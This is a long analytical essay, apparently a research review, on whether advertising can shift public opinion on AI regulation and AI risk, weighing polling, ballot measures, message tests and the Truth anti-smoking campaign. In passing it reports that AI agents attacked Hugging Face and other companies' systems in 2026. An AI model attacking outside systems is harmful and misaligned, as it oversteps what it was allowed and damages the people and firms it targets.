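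The voters fell into three groups of equal size. Two groups saw ads about immigration, including "Prosperous Future", in which a white woman says she used to think immigrants should "get in line" and then learned that no line exists. One of these groups also saw "Eddie", the story of a Latino business owner who came through the asylum process. The other also saw a spot in which two co-workers, MariCruz and Kandy, talk about the billions of dollars that undocumented workers pay in taxes. The third group saw "Open to All", in which an older Christian couple who own a small business say nobody should refuse to hire or serve people for being gay or transgender.

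The table gives each group's change in opinion in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.036 standard deviations is about 1.8 percentage points. Each opinion figure has a standard error of about 0.012, so chance alone could easily produce a figure anywhere between −0.024 and 0.024.

| Ad | Extra people who recalled such an ad | Opinion while the ad aired | One day after | Three days after |
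|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eddie", with "Prosperous Future" | 3.7 points | −0.012 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| MariCruz and Kandy, with "Prosperous Future" | 4.8 points | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| "Open to All" | 5.9 points | 0.036 | −0.008 | 0.004 |

Only "Open to All" had a clear effect, and it was no longer detectable a day after the ads stopped. With so many comparisons, one was likely to appear significant by chance, so Kalla and Broockman applied two corrections for multiple testing, and the result remained significant after both. Adjusting for people's answers to the baseline survey gave the study the precision of a sample about seven times as large. Without that adjustment, the effect on overall opinion would not have been statistically significant.

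"Open to All" mostly changed how people felt. While it aired, viewers reported warmer feelings toward gay and transgender people, and an index of prejudice improved by 0.054 standard deviations. An index of support for policies rose by 0.023 and support for a federal anti-discrimination law rose by 0.020, but chance could explain both increases. An AI group whose ad makes people uneasy about chatbots should not assume that the ad also makes them want a particular law.

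The MariCruz and Kandy ad raised the share of voters who knew that undocumented immigrants pay taxes by 4.7 points, from a little over a third, and the gain was still 3.8 points three days after the ads ended. Republicans learned the fact about as readily as Democrats. But voters' views on immigration hardly changed. Zaller's account explains this well, since one more consideration makes little difference to someone who already has dozens. Viewers may also have thought the taxes were irrelevant if they objected to people breaking the law.

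The groups also hoped the ads would lead people to act, for example by contacting their member of Congress. The researchers found no detectable change in how willing people were to do so, even among those who already supported the cause most strongly.

### Were those issues obscure?

Immigration was a poor test of the low-salience argument. It had divided the parties for years, and 22% of Trump's 2020 campaign ads mentioned it, although most of those ran after the experiment. Discrimination against transgender people was less prominent, and neither presidential campaign made LGBTQ rights a major theme of its ads. The one ad that moved opinion was about transgender discrimination, which fits the argument. But the ads also differed in their stories, speakers and demands, any of which could explain the result.

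The experiment does meet the condition of having few rival ads. Before it began, 95% of the voters could not recall any recent television ad about how businesses treat gay and lesbian people, and 85% could not recall one about the treatment of unauthorised immigrants and asylum seekers. Kalla and Broockman knew of no other large television campaign on either subject, for or against. The ads therefore had almost no competition, but three of the four still had very little effect.

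The voters in the study were also unusually engaged. About 92% of those who answered the final survey had voted in 2018, compared with 77% of the people the researchers originally invited. Zaller would expect such people to notice an ad but resist it. People who rarely think about politics might have changed their views more, though the study offers no support for that. Voters who scored below the median on a quiz about politics and the economy responded to "Open to All" slightly less than those above it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

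A better test would randomise ads of similar quality on several issues that differ in prominence, all in one experiment. Nobody appears to have run one. *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* is evidence that an issue ad can fail even when there are no opposing ads, but it doesn't show how much a lack of prior opinion helps.

### Ballot measures

Ballot measures are closer to the ideal case for issue advertising, because voters have no party label to guide them and many have not thought about the question before. In Kalla and Broockman's 2017 review, campaign contact had far larger effects in ballot measure campaigns than in general elections for candidates, though that result depends heavily on one mailing experiment.

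Ballot measures also give people a way to act on opinions about obscure issues, which they might otherwise never do. Someone who mildly favors an AI safety rule probably won't choose a senator because of it, but their vote for the rule on a ballot measure counts as much as a passionate supporter's. A group with a popular but neglected proposal might therefore get more from its ads in a state where citizens can put laws to a vote.

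On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Restrictions won in all but one by that count, and in all but two by Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reported that 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on large data centres. Without a control group, these results show which side was popular but not what any ad contributed. Advertising is unlikely to have decided the Trenton vote, given the 80% majority.

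### Opinion that moves easily also moves back

In the earlier example, a person with four considerations saw one ad, and their chance of supporting the policy rose from 50% to 60%. One ad from the other side adds a sixth consideration and brings the chance back to 50%. An advertiser who gains support because opinions are weak can therefore lose it as soon as a rival buys airtime.

California's Proposition 37 is a possible example. The 2012 measure would have required labels on genetically modified food, and polls that September put support above 60%. Food and seed companies spent roughly five times as much as the measure's supporters, and it lost with 48.6% of the vote. Support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches and people hear about costs, so the companies' ads may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a large majority for an unfamiliar rule can disappear when a well-funded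 industry opposes it, and the majorities for AI regulation could be just as fragile.

When both sides advertise about equally, their ads can cancel out, as rival candidates' ads can. In the television study of races from 2000 to 2018, the side with more ads gained, and the same advertising lead helped a candidate for state treasurer about 20 times as much as a presidential candidate. Being able to outspend the opposition therefore matters more on an obscure issue than on a well-known one. This is bad news for AI safety groups, because the industry has announced larger sums.

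The other objection is that raising support for a policy may change few votes. Suppose 60% of voters support a testing law for AI models and 3% of those supporters would change their vote over it. That is 1.8% of the electorate. An ad campaign that raises support to 65% but leaves the 3% unchanged adds 0.15 points to that share. A campaign that persuades nobody but raises the 3% to 5% adds 1.2 points, eight times as much. The numbers are invented, but a legislator worried about re-election will care far more about the second campaign. That campaign is also harder to run, because making people care about something for months takes more work than getting them to agree with it for a day.

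### Is AI still a low-salience issue?

In November 2025, AI was still an issue people rarely thought about in elections. AP's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025) reported on a poll of over 17,000 people who voted that month in California, New Jersey, Virginia and New York City. Their leading concerns were the economy, taxes, housing costs, health care, immigration and crime. AI was not among them. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that no exit poll could yet show whether people had voted with data centres in mind. It cited a September poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby.

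A year later, most Americans had an opinion about AI, and it was mostly negative. The Pulse of NH reported that in the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Negative views were also stronger, with 17% calling AI extremely bad and only 2% calling it extremely good. About two thirds opposed building new data centres. Yet people split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether AI was good for them personally. Many people seem to dislike AI's effect on society while finding it useful themselves, and an ad could appeal to either feeling.

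Regulation is popular too, as the Georgia and AP-NORC polls showed, but people can like a policy without thinking it important. Reason reported that only 3% of voters in NBC News' October poll named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. It argued, fairly, that this is far more than in 2024, when practically nobody would have given that answer. It also suggested that voters who named the cost of living were partly thinking of data centres and electricity bills. That is less certain. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers described in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), only 10% of respondents mentioned utility costs when asked about their opposition in their own words.

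### Where the 56 percent comes from

After the midterms, many people cited a much larger number from NBC News' exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Free Press Journal got the number from Stateline, a news service that covers state government, which got it from the poll. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* breaks it down into 23% for "crucial" and 33% for "major".

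The reports differ on what NBC asked voters to rate. Free Press Journal has "AI and data centers", Reason has "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin have just data centres. Someone worried about a noisy building near home could say yes to any of the three, but someone worried about human extinction has a clear reason to say yes only to the first. An AI-risk group that quotes the 56% as support for its cause is relying on that first wording, the most favourable to it.

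Broadband Breakfast reported that AI and data centres came last of the five issues in the exit poll, behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%. Voters could call every issue crucial, so the question measured whether an issue mattered to them at all, not whether it would decide their vote. The 56% is compatible with the 3% because they come from different NBC questions.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also put the share at over half. This may not be independent confirmation, because news organisations often share exit polls. In 2025, the polling company SSRS ran one set of voter polls for several of them. Voters may also adjust their reasons to fit their choice. A person who voted Democratic because of petrol prices and also dislikes data centres can honestly tell a pollster that both mattered.

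An issue that most voters rate as important can still be a weak subject for an ad, and ads about data centres did less well than the exit poll might suggest. Reason cited one analyst's finding that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, and operatives in both parties said the message was performing poorly. Reason attributed this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left Democrats with little contrast to draw with their opponents. Another possible explanation is that candidates in harder races were more likely to try the message.

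### Which parts of AI policy are still open

Opposition to data centres is partly opposition to AI. According to CBS News, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. But when the researchers in TPM let people give their reasons in their own words, 28% raised the environment, 15% their quality of life and only 13% a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Public attention to data centres carries over only partly to superintelligence or safety tests for new models, and many viewers would still learn something new from an ad about those.

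Questions about AI are becoming partisan at different speeds. In TPM's August survey, majorities of both parties opposed data centres in their communities, but the share was 24 points higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (52%). In the October poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI is bad for society, a gap of 16 points. The gap on extinction was also 16 points, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk. After the election, Climate Power published a Hart Research exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power campaigns on the subject and has an interest in that result. But PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported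 that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also had hard-line positions on data centres throughout their platforms.

If voters come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, the Vietnam pattern suggests that the Republicans who follow politics most closely will turn against it first. Safety groups have some time before that happens, since a majority of Georgia's likely Republican voters still favoured more regulation. Before buying airtime, they can use a survey to find out how firm such opinions are. They could ask a random half of the respondents about a proposal straight away and give the other half one sentence of the industry's best argument first. If support is 15 points lower in the second group, both the safety groups' ads and the industry's replies could probably change people's minds.

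## Which messages about AI risk persuade people in tests

People who see a warning about human extinction usually say straight afterwards that they are more worried about AI. When people compare several messages side by side, they tend to say that warnings about jobs and children would do more to make them act. None of the tests of AI-risk messages described here checked whether people were still worried a month later.

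### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction messages fail to mobilise the public. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, so they share the safety groups' aims, but they disagree about how to achieve those aims. They want campaigns to start with harms people already worry about, then use that worry to get laws passed that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

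Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. First, people avoid thinking about their own deaths, and according to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes them defend their existing view of the world and dismiss the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Third, people engage most with information they can relate to their own lives, and parents can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

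The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, is an awkward case for Trippenbach and colleagues because it shifted opinion on a threat to civilisation. They reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many people alive then had lived through the Second World War. By the same logic, extinction messages could become more effective as real incidents accumulate. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though that attack was far less serious than Hiroshima.

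An October 2025 test asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 15 questions showed a person four messages chosen at random and asked which were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything highly. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last.

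MaxDiff measures which message people prefer, and there was no control group that was shown no message. A jobs message could win most comparisons even if it would lead 3% of people to sign a petition and an extinction message would lead 2.9%, or if neither would lead anyone to sign. Respondents are also guessing which messages would persuade them, and they may guess wrong.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored badly and pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. The existential risk messages might also have been poor examples. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged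 18 to 24.

Participants in the Seismic researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A jobs ad could therefore worry many people without giving them a reason to call a legislator.

Making a risk personal can have a similar drawback. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments with an AI tool that writes personalised stories about the consequences of policies. In one study, on science funding, 13% of the responses about what went wrong described people focusing on a personal predicament instead of the policy. An ad about one grieving family could likewise lead viewers to blame one company or chatbot unless it connects the death to a missing law.

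### Extinction headlines against no headlines

The strongest evidence that extinction messages change beliefs comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not tone.

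In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. That is about five times the change in candidate ratings from the presidential ads that Coppock and colleagues tested, though the questions were very different. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons.

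The experiments tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The results mostly contradict it. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines led people to rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The third found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. Judging by its p-value, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, so the second experiment's result was probably a fluke or an overestimate.

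Respondents thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. An extinction campaign therefore seems unlikely to make the public care less about jobs or misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that this doesn't show how institutions would respond. Regulators and funders have limited time and money, and extinction warnings could draw those away from present harms even if the public's concerns stay the same.

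### When someone explains the argument

Others argue that people accept the extinction argument once someone explains it properly. This can't be tested with headlines, because they barely explain anything. Several researchers have tested longer explanations, but most questioned people before and after, without a control group.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from Kestin for 35 and took questions for 13. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

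The audience was already far more worried than most people. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who had just heard an hour of argument may also have felt some pressure to report more worry, even in anonymous answers.

People who said they had known little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by 12 points on average. Those who said they had known a great deal raised theirs by three, and the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by four. This fits the idea that ads persuade more when viewers have few existing opinions. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had learned a lot may have remembered knowing less than they did.

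In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks from AI. After reading them, participants viewed AI's impact on society more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they had not. Participants also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but it was unclear whether they worried more about losing control of AI. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

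The drop in confidence in testing could be a problem for FLI, whose chief executive wants outside experts to test AI systems before release. A frightening ad could persuade viewers that AI is dangerous but also make them doubt that testing would help. The drop is uncertain, however, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and one set may have drawn more pessimistic answers. More than 700 other people answered the same questions after reading neutral articles. Comparing their changes with those of the 97 would have removed this problem, but the published test for the 97 uses only the changes in their own answers.

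Among those other readers, Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that nobody knows how models "think", made little or no difference. A campaign probably has more to gain from choosing its argument than from worrying about such wording.

### Articles and videos compared

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that raises awareness of extinction risks, compared seven news articles and videos. It assigned 50 Americans to each item and asked them, before and after they read or watched it, how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century and how concerned they were, from 0 to 10.

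| Item | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article calling for a shutdown of advanced AI | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC interview calling for a six-month pause | 9 points | 1.3 |
| CNN interview on pausing AI experiments | 9 points | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* on stopping AI going rogue | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House's response | About 8 points | 0.7 |
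| *Time* article on why uncontrollable AI looks likelier | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on an AI pioneer's warning | About 4 points | 0.9 |

All seven messages raised both measures. The most extreme demand, a complete shutdown, produced the largest rise in readers' estimates of the chance of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reflexively reject messages about death. But when people are asked the same question again just after reading an article about AI wiping out humanity, they can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

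The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade more. More than 80% of the people who saw *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time* items trusted the outlet, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. Afterwards, 52% of *The Economist*'s readers newly listed AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction or ranked it higher than before, compared with about 30% for the two Fox items. But trust can't explain why two articles in the same magazine differed by seven points, and with 50 people per item, many of these gaps could be due to chance.

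Answers to the same question outside experiments show that awareness has risen. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk) that 7% of respondents named AI as one of the three most likely causes in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough because some respondents clearly don't take the questions seriously. With about 300 respondents, the last rise is still larger than chance would usually produce.

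In a small pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article on superintelligence built around an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This evidence is weaker than the Observatory's because Wilson relied on people's own reports of how much their views had changed.

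### One story with both kinds of risk

A campaign may be able to combine present harms and future catastrophe in one message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. It tested focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that one story in support of safety rules worked with all four groups. The story begins with current problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, moves to the Hugging Face attack as a sign of emerging problems, and ends with future catastrophes.

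This order would address two of the Seismic researchers' objections, because the audience starts with something familiar and reaches the catastrophe through an event that has already happened. But dial ratings measure approval rather than changes of mind, and focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would react. It would also be hard to fit all three stages into a 30-second ad.

### The chatbot that claims to change minds

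The AI Safety and Governance Fund and its partner organisation AIGSI run online ads about extinction and a chatbot that argues the case. Their *Preventing AI from killing everyone* asks donors for money to expand this work. It claims that when both sides can present their arguments, "our side wins", and that the chatbot's users moved, on average, "nearly halfway" toward completely changing their minds.

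The "nearly halfway" figure comes from a rating between 0 ("Not at all") and 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). But according to the page, the question was "How helpful was this?", so someone who found the chatbot helpful and already agreed with it could give a high score. The scale also doesn't show which way people changed their minds, so a person who became less worried about AI could truthfully choose 10. An average near 5 could mean that everyone changed their mind somewhat, or that half the users chose 10 and the rest chose 0.

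Even a better question would not have measured persuasion, because the people who answered had chosen to use the chatbot. Suppose 10,000 people see an ad. At the 5% click rate the two organisations report, 500 would click. If, hypothetically, 100 of them talked to the chatbot and 30 rated it, the average rating would describe 0.3% of the people who saw the ad. Those 30 are likely to be unusually curious about AI, and people who found the chatbot annoying probably left without rating it. The page treats users who came from untargeted ads as more representative, and they may be, but they still chose to click.

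The page reports no control group, so the news that week could explain some of the change. People are also poor judges of how much their views have changed, and they may exaggerate to be polite or to seem open-minded.

The ad results have the same weakness. AIGSI and AISGF say that their Reddit posts get clicks at several times the usual rate, for as little as $0.10 each and always under $0.50. This shows that the ads attract attention, which is valuable in itself. Their page also cites the comments as evidence that the ads are convincing people, but commenters are an even smaller and more motivated group than those who click.

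The organisations could afford a controlled experiment, because clicks from 2,000 people would cost between $200 and $1,000. They could send a random half to the persuasive chatbot and the other half to a chatbot that discusses something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions about AI a few weeks later. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much the chatbot persuades people, though only those who click on such ads.

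### What a controlled AI conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments of this kind on other subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions. Some then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for the position, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Afterwards everyone rated the position again.

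*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online and 8.3 for elite debaters, some of them world champions. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. So a chatbot could plausibly change many minds about AI risk too, at least among people willing to talk to it. Participants in the study were paid, however, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Most of the effect faded over the following months.

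The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so an honest campaign would have to check its chatbot's claims. A narrator can read only about 75 words in a 30-second ad, so a large effect from a long conversation is weak evidence of what a television spot would achieve.

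These results support the side that wants to explain the extinction argument, since facts and arguments clearly persuaded people. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on information. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most informative conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. So explaining the argument might win more agreement, while a message about children might get more people to call their representative.

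It is also unclear whether a campaign needs conversations with a chatbot. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which personalised messages and long exchanges with a chatbot persuaded people no better than a single basic argument. If the same is true of AI risk, a well-written page would persuade people as well as a chatbot, without the danger of the chatbot inventing facts.

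### A test closer to real life

Nearly all these tests showed the message to people who had agreed to pay attention. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* notes that political persuasion also requires getting people's attention. This matters for the dispute over content because a warning about extinction might make people pay attention to an ad or skip it, and a survey that requires everyone to read the message can't show which.

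Most of the tests also measured opinion within minutes, without showing people an opposing message. A reply could change which message is most persuasive. Build American AI already argues that a strong American industry keeps jobs at home, which directly answers a safety group's ad about job losses. An industry reply to an ad about extinction would have to dismiss the danger, which may be harder while AI agents are attacking other companies' systems.

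A better test would start with a survey on many subjects that includes a few questions about AI. Researchers would then randomly assign households to get one of three ads through their streaming services: one explaining the extinction risk, one about jobs and children, or one about something unrelated. Both AI ads would end with the same demand, such as outside testing before a company releases a model. A few days later, a random half of each group would also get an industry ad.

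A random half of the people would take another survey, apparently unrelated to the first, one day after the ads ended, and the other half would take it six weeks later. They would answer whether they support the testing law, what they think the country's most important problems are, and whether they also support a ban on superintelligence. The last question would test the Seismic researchers' hope that concern about everyday harms spreads to catastrophic ones, though they acknowledge that it might stop at small measures such as parental controls. The survey could end with an offer to send a message to the person's legislator, and a record of who accepts would measure action.

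The researchers would have to count everyone they assigned to an ad, including people who never watched it. Testing three ads, each with and without a reply, would require six groups. Measuring a one-point difference between two groups would take about 2,700 people in each, or about 16,000 completed interviews at each of the two dates, if the first survey helps as much as it did in Kalla and Broockman's television experiment. Opinions on AI are probably less settled than opinions on immigration, so the first survey would predict later answers less well and the study would need more people.

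A group with less money could run much of this online. It could place the ads before videos that people have chosen to watch and let viewers skip the ads after five seconds. The next day it could show the industry's reply to a random half of the viewers, then survey everyone a month later.

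## The truth anti-smoking campaign

The best evidence that years of advertising can change what large numbers of people do comes from Truth, an American campaign against teenage smoking. Its evaluators tracked how many teenagers smoked, which is a harder test than asking people their opinion minutes after they see an ad. They attributed about a fifth of a steep national fall in teenage smoking to the ads. Some other studies found no effect, and a campaign about AI could copy only part of what Truth did.

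### From Florida to national television

Florida settled a lawsuit against the tobacco industry in 1997 and used some of the money for a programme against youth smoking. The NSMC, a British social marketing centre, puts the programme's funding at $200 million over two years. Truth, the programme's advertising campaign, began in 1998. Teenagers were the obvious audience, because about 80% of American smokers start before they turn 18.

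The ads showed young people confronting tobacco companies about how they sold cigarettes and hid the harm, rather than telling teenagers what to do. The theory was that teenagers start smoking to look independent and rebellious, so the ads gave them the tobacco industry to rebel against. Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) set out this theory for the national version of the campaign in *Getting to the Truth*.

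In November 1998, 46 states settled their cases against the tobacco companies for $206 billion over the first 25 years. The agreement also set up the American Legacy Foundation, which took Truth national in February 2000. Its best-known ad, "Body Bags", showed young people piling 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each American whom smoking killed that day.

The foundation spent just over $324 million on the campaign from 2000 to 2002, including evaluation and legal costs, according to The Community Guide's *Reducing Tobacco Use and Secondhand Smoke Exposure*, a summary of economic studies. In 2002 alone, cigarette companies spent $12.5 billion on marketing, nearly 40 times the campaign's three-year total, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. But truth did not have to compete with cigarette commercials on television, where federal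 law had banned them since 1971.

### More ads, less smoking

Some parts of the country got far more of the ads than others. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*, used this variation to estimate the campaign's effect. If the ads worked, smoking should have fallen most where teenagers could see them most often, a pattern called a dose-response relationship.

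The researchers added up the gross rating points each of the country's 210 television markets had received since the launch. The totals ran from 647 to 22,389, or from about six exposures per teenager to more than 220. They compared these totals with the results of a national survey that asks about 50,000 pupils each spring whether they have smoked in the past 30 days. The surveys from 1997 to 1999 showed how much teenagers smoked before the campaign. The researchers adjusted for each pupil's background, local income, cigarette prices and each state's spending on tobacco control.

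The share of pupils who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The researchers estimated that without the ads it would have fallen only to 19.6%, so they attributed 1.6 of the 7.3 points, or about 22% of the fall, to Truth. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates evaluations of social programmes, this amounts to roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The link between exposure to the ads and lower smoking was weak in spring 2000, a few months after the launch, and clear by 2001, as expected if the effect builds up with repeated viewing.

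In a second study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009) used annual interviews to follow 8,904 people who were aged 12 to 17 in 1997. Every additional 10,000 GRPs, or about 100 exposures per person, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. They estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 adolescents from trying cigarettes by the end of 2004. At the prices assumed earlier for FLI's North Carolina campaign, 10,000 GRPs there would cost about $25 million, some 21 times FLI's budget for the state.

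These evaluators were not independent. The foundation's president co-wrote the 2005 paper, and the research institute where Farrelly worked coordinated the foundation's evaluations.

The published cost-effectiveness figures also rely on the 2005 estimate. In a study summarised by the Community Guide, Holtgrave and colleagues assumed that 169,800 of the 300,000 would otherwise have become long-term smokers, each with $13,072 in extra lifetime medical costs. They calculated that the campaign saved about $1.9 billion more than it cost. In their pessimistic case, which includes the medical costs of living longer, the campaign cost $4,302 for each year of healthy life it added, which is cheap by the standards of medicine. In the main analysis, the campaign would have broken even with only about 15% of the effect estimated in 2005.

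### The tobacco industry's own ads

From 1998 to 2002 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, ran a youth campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke". Its ads showed clean-cut teenagers explaining why they did not smoke, but left out addiction and long-term disease. Ten months after Truth's national launch, 75% of 12- to 17-year-olds could recall one of its television ads and 66% could recall one of Philip Morris's, so awareness was not the main difference between the campaigns.

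Farrelly and colleagues found that committed non-smokers, teenagers open to smoking and regular smokers were about equally receptive to Truth. Teenagers who were open to smoking or already smoked were significantly less receptive than committed non-smokers to Philip Morris's anti-smoking ads, although they were the ones such a campaign most needed to reach.

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, surveyed pupils in seven communities from 2000 to 2002. Those who remembered seeing Truth ads often were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the tobacco industry's "Think. Don't Smoke" ads were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but no more likely to start. This is weak evidence that the industry's ads backfired, because teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes may have paid more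 attention to them.

Philip Morris may not have cared whether its campaign reduced youth smoking. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, a 2025 study, summarises earlier research on the industry's internal documents, which found that the company never evaluated this and instead tracked press coverage and its own image. When an AI company advertises about the dangers of AI, as Anthropic did in July 2026, readers can ask the same question about its aims. If it wants to inform the public, and not just improve its reputation, it would measure what viewers learned about the risk as well as what they think of the company.

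### Prices, other policies and a failed experiment

Higher prices were probably the largest of many reasons teenagers smoked less after 1999. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (Wilson, Avila Tang and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 84 studies and rated the evidence as strong for price rises and moderate for media campaigns. A 10% price rise cut youth smoking by 1% to 14%. Cigarette prices rose sharply after the 1998 settlement. A 20% rise could therefore have reduced youth smoking by 2% to 28%, compared with a total fall of 29% from 1999 to 2002.

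Farrelly and colleagues adjusted for cigarette prices, but the adjustment may not have been adequate. Every market had zero exposure to the ads before 2000 and some exposure afterwards, so anything else that sped up the national decline in smoking in those years could look like an effect of the ads if the model did not fully capture it.

Another problem is that rural areas tend to have more smokers and got fewer Truth ads, which, as Davis and colleagues point out, would produce a dose-response pattern even if the ads did nothing. An earlier version of the 2005 analysis, which Healton, Farrelly and colleagues presented at a conference as *Evidence of a dose-response relationship*, allowed for fixed differences between markets and still credited the ads with 24% of the fall in smoking. That rules out the simplest version of the rural explanation, but not local changes that happened to coincide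 with heavier advertising.

Random assignment would have settled much of this, and the foundation tried it. The seven communities that Davis and colleagues surveyed were originally part of an experiment in which the researchers matched similar communities and randomly chose which would get extra Truth ads. In two of the communities, they raised advertising to 100–120% of the national average. Awareness of the campaign rose only modestly compared with the other communities, and the researchers found no significant differences in beliefs or smoking.

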